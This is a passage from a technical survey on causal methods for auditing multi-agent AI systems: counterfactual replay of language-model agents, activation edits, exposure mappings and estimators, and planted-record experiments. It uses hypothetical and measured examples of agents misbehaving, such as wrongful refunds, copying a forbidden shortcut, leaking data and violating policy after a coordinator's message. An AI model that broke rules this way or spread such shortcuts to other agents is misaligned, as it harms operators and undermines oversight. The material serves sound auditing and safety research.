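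Assuming noise monotonicity resolves the ambiguity. The analyst ranks the possible values of each variable and assumes that a higher noise value never leads to a lower-ranked result. Suppose the reviewer checks 90% of quick plans and 50% of cautious ones, and the noise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the reviewer checks a quick plan when the noise is above 0.1 and a cautious plan when it is above 0.5. If the log shows that the reviewer checked a quick plan, the noise was above 0.1, so the probability that the reviewer would also have checked a cautious plan is 0.5/0.9, or about 56%.

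If every variable satisfies the assumption, the counterfactual agent-specific effect is identifiable. Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove that a model with this property can reproduce the behavior of any system of the kind they study. The assumption therefore does not restrict what the agents do, but for the same reason logs cannot disprove it. It also requires an order on each variable's values, which is easy to choose for "check" and "no check" but not obvious for an agent's choice among a dozen tools.

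Language model researchers have used a different assumption. A model can pick each token, the unit of text it produces, by adding a random number to the log-probability of every candidate and taking the largest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reuses the same random numbers after the prompt changes, so the original token stays unless another candidate has become more likely relative to it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) starts from a finished text and infers random numbers that could have produced it. Both methods need the token probabilities, which an auditor of a hosted model may not have. Even with them, the answer depends on an untestable assumption about how the random numbers carry over from one situation to another.

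### What the graph and sepsis experiments found

Triantafyllou and colleagues first tested their estimates in a small simulation whose true causal model they knew. Six agents moved through a graph with three final nodes and succeeded if two of them reached each final node. Agent $i$ moved at random with probability $0.05 \times i$ and otherwise followed a shared rule. From 500 failed runs, they kept the 854 alternative actions that had at least a 75% chance of turning failure into success.

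Misestimating the agents' probabilities of moving at random by up to 0.05 left the estimated agent-specific effects fairly accurate, especially where the true effect was small. Ranking the moves in the wrong order could cause much larger errors, although exactly reversing the correct order caused little error. A rough estimate of how the agents behave may therefore be enough for an auditor, but a wrong assumption about how chance determines their moves can make the results much less accurate.

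In the sepsis simulator, the AI chose among eight treatments, and the agents had to keep the patient alive for 20 rounds or get the patient discharged sooner. The researchers varied how much the clinician trusted the AI and took 100 failed runs at each level of trust. They studied 9,197 alternative actions, each with at least an 80% chance of changing the outcome.

Even at a high trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, most of the apparent benefit of a different recommendation came from how the clinician would have reacted. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. The path-specific measure remained positive at that point, even though the clinician was making no independent decisions.

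The true causal model of the sepsis simulator was unknown, so the researchers had to choose an order for each variable. Five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar trends. The 40% figure applies only to actions selected for their large total effects, so it is not an estimate of how often ordinary actions work through other agents.

### Effects through agents and through the environment

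An action can also change the outcome without any agent reacting to it, as when a treatment acts directly on the patient. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits an action's total effect into a part that passes through all the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the state of the environment.

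The effect through the agents and the effect with all later actions frozen do not necessarily sum to the total effect. In the planner example they are +30 and −5 points, which sum to +25, but the total effect is +10. The two figures differ because the plan and the check interact. Skipping the check does more damage to a quick plan than to a cautious one.

The correct formula is

$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect through agents} - \text{reverse state-specific effect}$$

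The analyst gets the last term by letting the agents behave as they would after the alternative action, then switching the action itself back to the original. With no check, going from the cautious plan back to the quick one raises the leak probability from 0.20 to 0.40, a change of +20 points. The total is then 30 − 20 = 10 points, as it should be. The cautious plan itself lowers the leak probability by 20 points, but the reviewer's reaction raises it by 30.

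In one simulated sepsis case, a different decision by the clinician at step 10 would have saved the patient with a probability of 82%. About 45.6% of that effect came through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and the other 54.4% came through the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the effect through later actions between the clinician and the AI. They suggest using such figures to assign blame, so that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's reactions would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all of it.

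The researchers also ran tests in a grid world where a planner running on a language model told two other agents which objects to fetch and where to deliver them. They forced an agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one in one test, and forced the planner to tell the agent to do so in another. Both changes had the same total effect on the reward, but the forced instruction worked entirely through the agents' responses, so it had no effect when the agents were frozen.

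Open-loop replay is seriously limited for auditing coordinators, because an orchestrator that only sends messages doesn't change the environment directly. If the auditor rewrites one of its messages and replays the other agents' recorded actions, the final state of the environment will be the same however harmful the new message is.

### Replaying language-model agents

Closed-loop replay is usually the practical choice for language-model agents, because an auditor can restore a saved state and let the models continue. *Causal Agent Replay* treats a run as a structural causal model with three variables at each step $k$: the context $s_k$ in which the agent decides, the action $a_k$ that the model samples given that context, and the observation $o_k$ that a tool returns. A scoring function gives the whole run a value $y$ between 0 and 1.

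The software lets the auditor intervene in five ways: redraw an action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the context, or switch to another model from that step onward. After any of these, the agent makes every later decision afresh. The auditor repeats the continuation $K$ times to get a distribution of outcomes with a confidence interval.

Redrawing an action is the basic test of whether a step mattered, but when the agent redraws step $k$, it also redraws every later step. An early step that had no influence can then seem important, because the later step that decided the outcome is also redrawn and may come out differently.

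For example, suppose a support agent looks up an order, decides whether to give a refund, and writes a confirmation. The agent gives a wrongful refund 30% of the time, regardless of the other two steps, and it gave one in the recorded run. The table shows how often the run would end in a wrongful refund if the auditor went back to each step.

| Step | Redraw this step and continue | Repeat the recorded action and continue |
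|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% | 30% |
| Decide on the refund | 30% | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 100% |

The first column suggests that looking up the order mattered as much as the decision. *Causal Agent Replay* resolves this with a "point-of-commitment" rule, which takes the cause to be the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. Here that step is the refund decision, since redrawing the confirmation no longer helps.

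The rule selects the last step at which the failure could have been avoided, which is not always the step most in need of repair. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous mistake in 30% of runs and a reviewer catches 20% of such mistakes. In the recorded run, the planner made one and the reviewer missed it. With 100 replays per step, the rule would almost certainly select the reviewer, because redrawing the review prevents the failure in about 20 of them. With only ten replays per step, the interval for the reviewer would usually include zero, and the rule would select the planner. In a population with several reviewers in sequence, the rule will tend to select the last one with any chance of stopping the failure.

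*Causal Agent Replay* includes tests on artificial systems with known causes. In a three-step system where only the middle step mattered, the rule picked that step, and redrawing the step after it had no significant effect. In a second system, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong. The single-step effects added up to more than the true total. The Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. They summed to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91.

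These tests show that the calculations work when the causal structure is simple and known, but not how often the method finds the right step in a real population. The demonstrations also used mock tools, because real ones can have side effects that a replay cannot undo.

### Comparing against a replay of the original action

The second column of the table suggests another remedy. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, compare each corrected action with a placebo, in which the agent's own recorded action is repeated at the same step and the agent then continues afresh:

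$$\text{effect of the correction} = \bar{Y}_{\text{corrected}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{placebo}}$$

Each $\bar{Y}$ is the share of continuations that succeed. Later steps are random in both sets, so their chance of going better the second time cancels out on average. In the refund example, only the decision step has an effect. In the planner and reviewer example, redrawing the planner's step has the larger effect. It lowers the failure rate from 80% to 24%, while redrawing the reviewer's step lowers it from 100% to 80%.

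Canale and Soulis used this score to test whether language models could find and correct mistakes by a single agent doing office work for a simulated online shop. They studied 62 failed runs, with five continuations per condition. The placebo, which repeated the agent's own action at a random step, led to success 27.7% of the time. Without it, an auditor could have credited those recoveries to the correction being tested. The placebo can also reveal harm. In one case, the proposed correction succeeded in none of five continuations, while repeating the original action succeeded in three.

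Chance matters just as much in systems with several agents. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 successful runs from three multi-agent frameworks and repeated each three times with the same settings. In 39 of the 54 cases, at least one repeat failed, even though the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their choices, was set to zero. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for a step whose replacement turns failure into success, but when outcomes vary this much, a single such change is weak evidence that the replaced step caused the failure.

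Luan and colleagues also built a tool, SymTrace, that feeds the agents their recorded model and tool responses up to a chosen step, then lets them continue live. When they applied it to 536 failed runs, the same failure recurred in 80.78% of replays, compared with 67.97% when they restarted the task from the beginning. The gap was about 26 percentage points when the tool could reuse at least nine recorded steps, but in most cases it could reuse only two or three.

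Even without a forced action, a run that starts from an exact copy of the past can turn out differently from the original. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered the original request but rejected the replayed one with a "too many requests" error. An auditor who compares the run with the forced action to the original recording would count such changes as part of the action's effect. Running the placebo at about the same time as the forced run, against the same services, makes this mistake less likely.

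### Editing a model's internals

Auditors with access to a model's weights can intervene on its internal activations instead of its visible actions. A common test measures how an edit changes the model's next output, but it may miss what happens once that output enters the history that both agents read.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studied pairs of agents playing ten rounds of simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In some games, each agent could send a short, non-binding message before every round. The study measured how often an agent switched between its two possible actions from one round to the next. Across four small open-weight models, messages reduced the average switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9%.

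They also replayed recorded games open-loop. They kept the history fixed, deleted only the current message from the prompt, and used the model's new action probabilities to calculate the expected amount of switching. The table compares the two results as percentage-point reductions in switching.

| Model | Current message, history frozen | All messages, games played afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.9 | 83.2 |
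| Granite 3.3 8B | −0.8 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.4 | 14.5 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 4.4 | 8.3 |

An auditor who looked only at the frozen histories would conclude that messages have almost no effect on Granite. The columns differ in more than the type of replay, since the first removes one message and the second removes all of them. But that is part of the problem with freezing, because the recorded history already contains the effects of earlier messages, and deleting the latest message leaves them in place.

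The researchers then edited the activations of Qwen and Falcon in the prisoner's dilemma. At each of 14 layers, they found the direction that separated messages about mutual benefit from messages about putting oneself first. In a one-step test, they added this direction and measured the change in the model's preference between its two actions. In a closed-loop test, they removed it at every action choice and let the agents play all ten rounds again. They ran 60 pairs of edited and unedited games per layer.

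Removing the direction at layer 22 of Qwen raised the switching rate from 6.0% to 70.0%. The model's action probabilities were far from even in each round, but the action it favored often changed from one round to the next. A test of the model's certainty in any single round would not have revealed the switching.

The one-step test was a poor guide to which layers mattered over a whole game:

| Model and layer | One-step effect on action preference | Change in switching over ten rounds (percentage points) |
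|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 20 | 0.098 | +9.9 |
| Qwen, layer 22 | 0.209 | +64.0 |
| Qwen, layer 26 | 0.130 | −3.4 (not significant) |
| Falcon, layer 20 | 0.035 | +58.1 |
| Falcon, layer 24 | 0.025 | +13.3 |
| Falcon, layer 28 | 0.022 | +1.9 (not significant) |

In Qwen, the one-step effect was larger at layer 26 than at layer 20, but only the edit at layer 20 significantly changed the games. In Falcon, the one-step effects were all small, while the effects on whole games ranged from almost nothing to 58 points. Some of the mismatch may be because one test added the direction and the other removed it.

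Lorè and colleagues compared the one-step edits with random edits of the same size, but they made no such comparison for the closed-loop removals. Removing some other direction at layer 22 might therefore also have made Qwen switch more. To attribute the change to this particular direction, an auditor would need to replay the games with random directions removed.

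## Exposure mappings

An exposure mapping is the auditor's rule for which assignments are equivalent for a given agent. It takes the assignment $z$ and the agent's relevant traits $\theta_i$, usually a list of the agents connected to it, and returns the agent's exposure:

$$d_i = f(z, \theta_i)$$

The mapping is correctly specified if any two assignments that give an agent the same exposure also give it the same outcome:

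$$f(z, \theta_i) = f(z', \theta_i) \;\Rightarrow\; y_i(z) = y_i(z')$$

Suppose each of 100 agents has six neighbours that can influence it directly. If an agent's outcome depends only on its own treatment and its neighbours' treatments, it has $2^7 = 128$ potential outcomes instead of $1.27 \times 10^{30}$. Karwa and Airoldi (2023) give this counting rule in *On the admissibility of Horvitz-Thompson estimator for estimating causal effects*. If the number of treated neighbours matters but not which ones, only 14 potential outcomes remain.

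The idea of an exposure mapping predates the term. Manski (2010), in *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, wrote a person's response as a function of the treatments that everyone receives, then assumed that the response stays constant across certain sets of treatments. This assumption can range from letting only the person's own treatment matter to imposing no restriction. Manski's later work uses the term "effective treatments", which Aronow and Samii describe as functionally equivalent to their exposure mapping. They write the traits $\theta_i$ separately, so that one mapping can cover agents with different neighbours.

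### Mappings for different agent systems

The table runs from the simplest assumption to broader ones. The agent's own treatment is part of the exposure in every row.

| What else matters | Possible exposures | A system it could describe | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Agents on separate machines with separate reviewers | The assignment, and evidence that the agents really are isolated |
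| The number of treated neighbours | 14 with six neighbours | Interchangeable coding agents that read one another's changes | Which agents can read whose messages and files |
| Which neighbours are treated | 128 with six neighbours | A team with a planner, several workers and a reviewer | The same, plus each agent's role |
| The share of the whole population treated | 200 with 100 agents | Agents that share a queue, a market price or a monitor | A complete list of the agents using the shared resource |

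Counting treated neighbours assumes that they all have the same influence, and researchers often simplify further. *Learning and Testing Exposure Mappings of Interference using Graph Convolutional Autoencoder* (Huber, Kueck and Mattes, 2026) mentions a mapping that records only whether at least one neighbour is treated, which would suit agents that copy a trick after seeing it once. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) lists two other common choices, the average treatment among neighbours and a threshold on that average. None of these mappings would suit a team in which changing the planner's prompt affects a worker far more than changing another worker's prompt does.

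The bottom row has a different problem. In a large population, the share of agents treated is almost the same for everyone in a run, so each run shows outcomes at only one level of exposure.

The auditor should list each agent's neighbours from permissions or earlier runs, before any agent gets the new prompt. If the prompt makes agents send more messages, a list based on messages from the experiment will depend on the treatment, and the auditor can no longer calculate the exposure probabilities from the random assignment alone.

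Logs may also miss links. *Causal inference with misspecified network interference structure* (Weinstein and Nevo, 2023) shows that the largest possible bias from using a wrong network depends on how far its exposure probabilities diverge from the true network's. An unlogged file shared by two agents may therefore add little bias, while one shared by hundreds could make the calculated exposures meaningless. The paper also proposes an estimator that uses several candidate networks at once, which could help an auditor who has separate logs for chat, files and tool calls.

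Even a complete list of direct links may not capture all interference. Loomba and Eckles (2025), in *Policy relevance of causal quantities in networks*, point to a concern in earlier work that dependence can spread through the whole network if units respond to their neighbours' outcomes as well as their treatments. For example, a new prompt can change one agent's code, which changes a second agent's code, which changes a third's, even though the third has no direct link to the first.

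### Weighting agents by their chance of exposure

The auditor decides by coin flip which agents get the prompt, but each agent's exposure also depends on the network. An agent with many neighbours will usually have at least one that is treated, so the agents with no treated neighbours are not a representative sample of the population.

In an example audit of 160 agents, 80 have one neighbour and 80 have three. The auditor gives each agent the prompt with probability 1/2 and wants to know how often agents break a rule when neither they nor their neighbours have received the prompt. The auditor first calculates each agent's probability of having this exposure, which is $1/4$ for an agent with one neighbour and $1/16$ for an agent with three.

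In general, the probability is the sum over all assignments that produce the exposure:

$$\pi_i(d) = \sum_{z:\, f(z,\theta_i) = d} \Pr(Z = z)$$

When there are too many assignments to list, the auditor can draw random ones by computer and count how often each exposure occurs, without running any agents. Aronow and Samii calculate that 10,593 draws keep the resulting relative bias below 0.5% when the rarest exposure has a probability of 0.0005.

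Suppose that agents with no prompt nearby break the rule 10% of the time if they have one neighbour and 40% if they have three. The correct average is 25%. In a typical run, 20 agents with one neighbour and five with three neighbours have no prompt nearby, and two of each type break the rule. The simple average over these 25 agents is 4/25, or 16%, because agents with three neighbours are underrepresented.

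The Horvitz-Thompson estimator corrects this by dividing each observed outcome by the probability of observing it:

$$\hat{\mu}_{HT}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\, D_i = d} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i(d)}$$

Here $D_i$ is the exposure that agent $i$ actually had and $Y_i$ is its outcome. Each rule-breaker with one neighbour counts four times and each with three neighbours counts 16 times. There are two of each, so the estimate is $(2 \times 4 + 2 \times 16)/160$, or 25%. To estimate an effect, the auditor computes the same estimate for another exposure and subtracts one from the other.

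These estimates are correct on average but can be far off in a single run. Suppose ten of the well-connected agents have the exposure instead of five, and four of those ten break the rule. The estimate rises to $(2 \times 4 + 4 \times 16)/160 = 45\%$, although neither type of agent has become more likely to misbehave. If all 30 agents with the exposure broke the rule, the estimated rate would be 150%.

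The Hájek estimator avoids such results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of agents:

$$\hat{\mu}_{H}(d) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, D_i = d} Y_i/\pi_i(d)}{\sum_{i:\, D_i = d} 1/\pi_i(d)}$$

In the unlucky run, the weights sum to $20 \times 4 + 10 \times 16 = 240$, so the estimate is $72/240 = 30\%$. The Hájek estimator has a small bias that shrinks as the population grows, but it usually varies less.

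Karwa and Airoldi give a theoretical reason to prefer the Hájek estimator. Under coin-flip assignment, the number of agents with a given exposure is random, and they prove that some other linear estimator then has a smaller mean squared error than Horvitz-Thompson, whatever the true effect is. No other estimator improves on Hájek in this way, provided the Hájek weights exceed one. They also propose a version of Horvitz-Thompson that uses probabilities conditional on how many agents had each exposure. This version is unbiased and avoids the same weakness, but the conditional probabilities are hard to compute.

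Aronow and Samii tested the weighting in simulations based on real friendship networks from 144 American school classes. They simulated giving a treatment to a tenth of the students and measured how many after-school activities each student took part in. Having a treated friend raised an untreated student's number of activities by 25%, or about half an activity on average. The unweighted comparison overstated this effect by 0.42, and its 95% confidence interval missed the true value in all 500 repetitions. The Horvitz-Thompson and Hájek estimates had no perceptible bias.

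### Estimating the margin of error

Exposures of nearby agents are linked, because the same coin flip can affect several of them. The variance therefore depends on $\pi_{ij}(d)$, the probability that agents $i$ and $j$ both have exposure $d$. If outcomes are fixed and only the assignment is random, the variance of the Horvitz-Thompson average is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_i \frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}\,y_i^2 + \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i}\left(\frac{\pi_{ij}}{\pi_i \pi_j} - 1\right) y_i y_j\right]$$

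where every term refers to exposure $d$. The first sum grows when exposures are rare. The double sum grows when agents tend to have the exposure together.

Some pairs of agents can never both receive a given exposure in the same run. For example, two neighbours cannot both be the only treated agent in their neighbourhood. The auditor therefore never observes both outcomes together under that exposure and cannot estimate the product $y_i y_j$. Aronow and Samii replace it with $(y_i^2 + y_j^2)/2$, which is never smaller, so the resulting margin of error is too wide on average. In the school simulation, the average standard error for the combined effect of treating students and their friends was about twice the true spread of the Hájek estimates.

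The usual 95% interval also requires each agent's exposure to depend on only a limited number of other agents. Aronow and Samii say that this condition fails if changing one unit's treatment affects the exposure of all the others. An orchestrator that instructs every worker is such a unit.

### When almost no agent has the exposure

To estimate the whole-population effect, the auditor would like to compare fully treated agents (those treated along with all their neighbours) to fully untreated ones (those untreated along with all their neighbours). If a fair coin decides each agent's treatment and each agent has six neighbours, each of these exposures has a probability of $(1/2)^7 = 1/128$. A population of 256 will then have, on average, two fully treated agents and two fully untreated ones.

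Each fully treated agent has a weight of 128, so each one that breaks the rule adds $128/256$, or 50 percentage points, to the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the rule-breaking rate. Overlapping neighbourhoods make the estimate even more variable. If the agents form a ring and each influences the three on either side, fully treated agents tend to occur next to one another, and about 37% of runs have none.

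An agent with 99 neighbours has a probability of $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, of being fully treated. A hundred runs would give the auditor about 200 fully treated agents in the six-neighbour population, but no feasible number of runs would produce one in a population where all 100 agents influence one another.

Raising the treatment probability produces more fully treated agents but fewer fully untreated ones to compare them with. If each agent has a 90% chance of getting the prompt, about 122 of the 256 agents will be fully treated, but each agent's chance of being fully untreated falls to one in ten million. A better remedy is to assign the prompt to clusters of connected agents, so that neighbours usually share the same treatment.

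Statisticians call the problem a lack of overlap or positivity. Sometimes no design can fix it. For example, an agent with one neighbour can never have two treated neighbours. The auditor then has to leave that agent out, and the result describes only the agents that could have had both exposures.

Poor overlap may also have affected the school experiment that Aronow and Samii analysed. Half of 56 schools hosted an anti-conflict programme, and the outcome was whether students wore its wristband. Compared with students in schools without the programme, participants were about 30 percentage points more likely to wear one, whether or not any of their friends took part. Non-participants with a participating friend were about 15 points more likely to wear one, with a 95% interval from 10 to 21. For participants, the interval ran from 26 to 34 points if they had participating friends, but from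 3 to 58 if they had none. A likely reason for the wider interval is that many students had little chance of taking part while none of their friends did.

### Accepting agents that are mostly surrounded

An auditor can include more agents in the comparison by relaxing the exposure condition. Thiyageswaran, McCormick and Brennan (2024), in *Data-adaptive exposure thresholds for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator of the Average Treatment Effect*, study a rule with a threshold $h$. A treated agent qualifies if at least a fraction $h$ of its neighbours are treated, and an untreated agent qualifies if at most $1-h$ of them are. At $h = 1$ this is the strict comparison, which requires all of a treated agent's neighbours to be treated and none of an untreated agent's. At $h = 0$ every agent qualifies, so the auditor compares all treated agents with all untreated agents.

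A lower threshold reduces the variance but adds bias, because the agents that qualify have a mixture of neighbours. If spillover rises in proportion to the treated share of an agent's neighbours, reaching $\gamma$ when all are treated, the average estimate differs from the true whole-population effect by

$$-2\gamma\,(1 - \bar{e}_h)$$

where $\bar{e}_h$ is the average treated share around the treated agents that qualify. This is a rewritten form of a result that Thiyageswaran and colleagues prove for agents on a ring with fair coins.

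In this example, 256 agents have six neighbours each, and agent $i$ breaks the rule with probability $0.05 + 0.10\,z_i + 0.30\,e_i$, where $e_i$ is the treated share of its neighbours. The whole-population effect is 0.40. The last two columns give the root mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation. These figures are rough and assume that outcomes are independent and that exactly the expected number of agents qualifies.

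| Threshold $h$ | Agents that qualify, per group | Average estimate | Error with one run | Error with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/6 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 5/6 | 14 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 4/6 | 44 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 3/6 | 84 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 128 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Allowing one mismatched neighbour is best with one run, but the strict threshold is clearly better with 100, because repetition reduces random variation without changing the bias. An auditor who can do many runs should therefore not adopt a loose threshold from a field where researchers get only one experiment.

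The best threshold also depends on the strength of the spillover, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. Thiyageswaran and colleagues estimate this strength from the same experiment. They fit a straight line to outcomes against the treated share of neighbours and use its slope to estimate the bias at each threshold. They then pick the threshold that minimises the sum of the squared bias and the estimated variance. A steeper line leads to a stricter threshold. In their simulations, this method did better than fixing the threshold beforehand.

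The method works best when the fitted line has about the right slope near the ends, where nearly all or nearly none of an agent's neighbours are treated. If a fair coin decides each agent's treatment and each agent has six neighbours, 78% of agents have two, three or four treated neighbours, so there is little data at the ends. If agents adopt a bad habit only when all their neighbours have it, the line will be too shallow, and the method may choose a loose threshold when a strict one is needed.

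### Using a mapping that is incomplete

A mapping simple enough to be useful usually leaves something out. Sävje (2024), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, points out that researchers use mappings for two separate purposes: to define the effect they want to know about, and to state an assumption about how interference works. A researcher can define the effect without making the assumption. For example, "the effect of having a treated neighbour" can be a sensible quantity even when more distant agents also affect the outcome.

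To define it, Sävje averages an agent's outcome over all the assignments that give it the same exposure, weighted by how likely the experiment is to produce them:

$$\bar{y}_i(d) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,y_i(Z) \mid D_i = d\,], \qquad \tau(a,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\bar{y}_i(a) - \bar{y}_i(b)\big]$$

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is unbiased for $\tau(a,b)$ no matter how much the mapping omits, as long as every agent has a nonzero probability of each exposure. Aronow and Samii proved essentially the same result earlier.

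Even so, $\tau(a,b)$ may not be the effect that an operator cares about. Suppose that in the population of 256, part of the spillover comes through a shared notebook that every agent reads. The probability of breaking the rule is now $0.05 + 0.10\,z_i + 0.12\,e_i + 0.18\,s_i$, where $s_i$ is the treated share of all the other agents. The whole-population effect is still 0.40. An auditor who knows only about the six neighbours, and compares treated agents whose neighbours are all treated with untreated agents whose neighbours are all untreated, will get about 0.22 on average. This correctly estimates the effect of treating an agent and its neighbours while about half of the remaining agents have the prompt, but it understates the effect of giving everyone the prompt by almost half.

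An unbiased estimate can still be useless if it varies too much. For the estimate to converge as the population grows, Sävje requires two kinds of dependence to fade. One is dependence between the agents' exposures, which doesn't fade if the exposure is the treated share of the whole population, or if neighbourhoods grow in proportion to the population.

The other is dependence between specification errors. An agent's specification error is the difference between its actual outcome and its average outcome for the exposure it received. The errors can be large as long as they are not correlated. Interference may even affect every agent if it is weak, as in a market where each small trader has a negligible effect on the price.

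Errors are correlated when the assignment can tip the whole population from one state to another. Sävje's examples are a vaccine trial that may or may not produce herd immunity and a market with two possible equilibria. The agents that copy a forbidden shortcut are a similar case. Ten of 100 agents start using it unprompted, and the other 90 copy it once they see five users. Suppose a new prompt stops an agent from ever using the shortcut, and each agent has an independent 50% chance of getting the prompt. In about 62% of runs, at least five of the ten initiators lack the prompt, so copying takes off. All the untreated agents then use the shortcut and none of the treated ones do, a difference of 100 percentage points. In the other runs, the difference averages about 7 points. The expected effect is a reduction of about 65 points, but no single run will give an estimate close to that. The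 problem would remain in a larger population with the same kind of tipping point. Sävje suggests isolating parts of the population from one another, or choosing a design that makes one state very likely.

Margins of error are harder to get right than the estimates. If the exposure mapping is incomplete, Aronow and Samii's variance estimator can underestimate the variance. An auditor who suspects that certain agents influence one another can widen the margin by treating them as pairs that never have the two exposures together. If the shape of the estimate's distribution is unknown, an interval of 4.47 standard errors on either side, rather than the usual 1.96, has at least 95% coverage, provided the standard error is reliable.

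A learned exposure mapping is still uncertain. In *Causal Inference under Interference with Learned Exposure Mappings* (2026), several models of how pollution travels predicted pollution levels about equally well, yet the spillover estimates based on them ranged from 1.78 to 2.27, when the true value was 2.0. Good predictions of agents' behavior are therefore weak evidence that a learned mapping is right, although *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (2026) offers a way to test a proposed one. *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers* (2026) observes that reported intervals typically take the chosen details of the mapping as given, so they leave out the uncertainty about those details.

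### Deciding what to deploy

Auerbach, Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan (2024) object to Sävje's proposal in *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking*. They accept the mathematics but doubt that anyone can use the result to make a decision. Their example is a police department that adds officers to randomly chosen city blocks. If criminals move to other blocks, comparing blocks will make it look as if the officers prevented crimes that happened elsewhere. Auerbach and colleagues show that when the analyst is wrong about which blocks affect which, the estimated spillover can have essentially any size and either sign.

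The same can happen with incomplete agent logs. Suppose every agent has six neighbours. For half the agents, each treated neighbour raises the chance of a leak by 0.01 through chat messages. For the other half, each treated neighbour lowers it by 0.03 through a shared file of safety notes. With all neighbours treated, the average spillover is $(0.06 - 0.18)/2 = -0.06$. If the logs cover only the chat, the auditor will find a harmful spillover and might reject a prompt that reduces leaks overall.

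Auerbach and colleagues say an incomplete mapping can still be used in two ways. A nonzero spillover estimate is evidence against the hypothesis of no spillover. If all spillovers are known to have the same sign, the estimate also shows whether they are positive or negative. Both uses matter in a safety audit, where an early question is often whether agents that should be isolated are affecting each other.

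Loomba and Eckles find that even when the exposure mapping is correct, the average outcome for each exposure may not be enough to choose how many agents to treat. Suppose half the agents behave better, but only when exactly one of their neighbours has a new prompt. Half the population has two neighbours each and the other half has 20. If the operator gives the prompt to 5% of agents at random, the chance of having exactly one treated neighbour is about 10% for an agent with two neighbours and 38% for an agent with 20. At 50%, the chances are 50% and almost zero. The lower rate is better if the agents with 20 neighbours are the ones that improve, and the higher rate is better if the agents with two are. The average outcome for each exposure is the same whichever half improves.

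The average outcome at each exposure is enough to predict a policy's overall result only if the policy gives every agent the same probability of each exposure. Treating everyone or no one meets this condition when the exposure is the treated share of neighbours, because that share is then 1 or 0, respectively, for every agent with neighbours. The condition can fail when the exposure is the number of treated neighbours, because agents have different numbers of neighbours. Loomba and Eckles recommend choosing between policies by estimating the expected average outcome, which is the average over all agents and all the assignments the policy could produce. An auditor could measure it by running the population under each policy, without deciding which neighbours matter.

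## Setting directly what each agent sees

When an auditor assigns a new prompt by coin flips, the network determines each agent's exposure, and the exposures of most interest may rarely occur. AI agents mostly influence one another through text, so the auditor can often set exposure directly by writing that text and randomizing which agents read which version, then measure what each agent does next.

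### What a planted record identifies

The auditor prepares two versions of a record that differ in one respect, such as whether a teammate is shown cheating. The auditor then gives many fresh copies of the agent the same task, tools and instructions, and randomly assigns each copy one version to read. Each copy has its own workspace, so the copies cannot influence one another and each counts as a separate observation. The auditor needs no exposure mapping, because the assigned record is the exposure, and can give half the copies an exposure that would be rare in a live population.

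Let $m(r)$ be the probability that an agent breaks a rule after reading record $r$. The experiment estimates the agent's response to the cheat:

$$m(r_{\text{cheat}}) - m(r_{\text{clean}})$$

The rate of rule-breaking in a live population also depends on $p(r)$, the share of agents that read each record:

$$\text{overall rate} = \sum_r p(r)\, m(r)$$

Suppose agents break the rule 1% of the time after reading a clean record and 31% of the time after reading one with a cheat. The overall rate is then 2.5% if 5% of records contain a cheat, and 16% if half do. An experiment with planted records does not estimate $p(r)$, how often agents read each kind of record. In a live population, $p(r)$ also changes over time, because every agent that cheats leaves a cheat for others to read. The experiment lacks this feedback because no other agent reads what the tested agent writes.

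During a long run, the auditor can repeatedly randomize what an agent sees. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) describes experiments that flip a fair coin at every eligible point, for instance to decide whether a coding agent gets adversarial or neutral feedback after a failed submission. Earlier flips may have changed the agent's situation, but each new flip is still random given the history so far. One set of runs therefore yields estimates for many situations without replays.

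### Real, placebo and hidden messages

The effect of a message depends on what the auditor compares it with. Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, ran small teams of agents until a coordinator had written its recommendation to the executor, the agent that acts. Zhu then froze everything up to that point and tested the executor with the real message, with no message, and with a placebo in the same format but without useful content. The executor chose between checking a prerequisite before acting, acting directly, and doing nothing. Zhu ran each choice in two simulated worlds, one where direct action was allowed and one where it broke a policy. The teams of four agents produced these results over 960 matched sets:

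| | Real message | Placebo | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations where direct action was forbidden | 21.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Task success where direct action was allowed | 96.5% | 65.9% | 55.9% |

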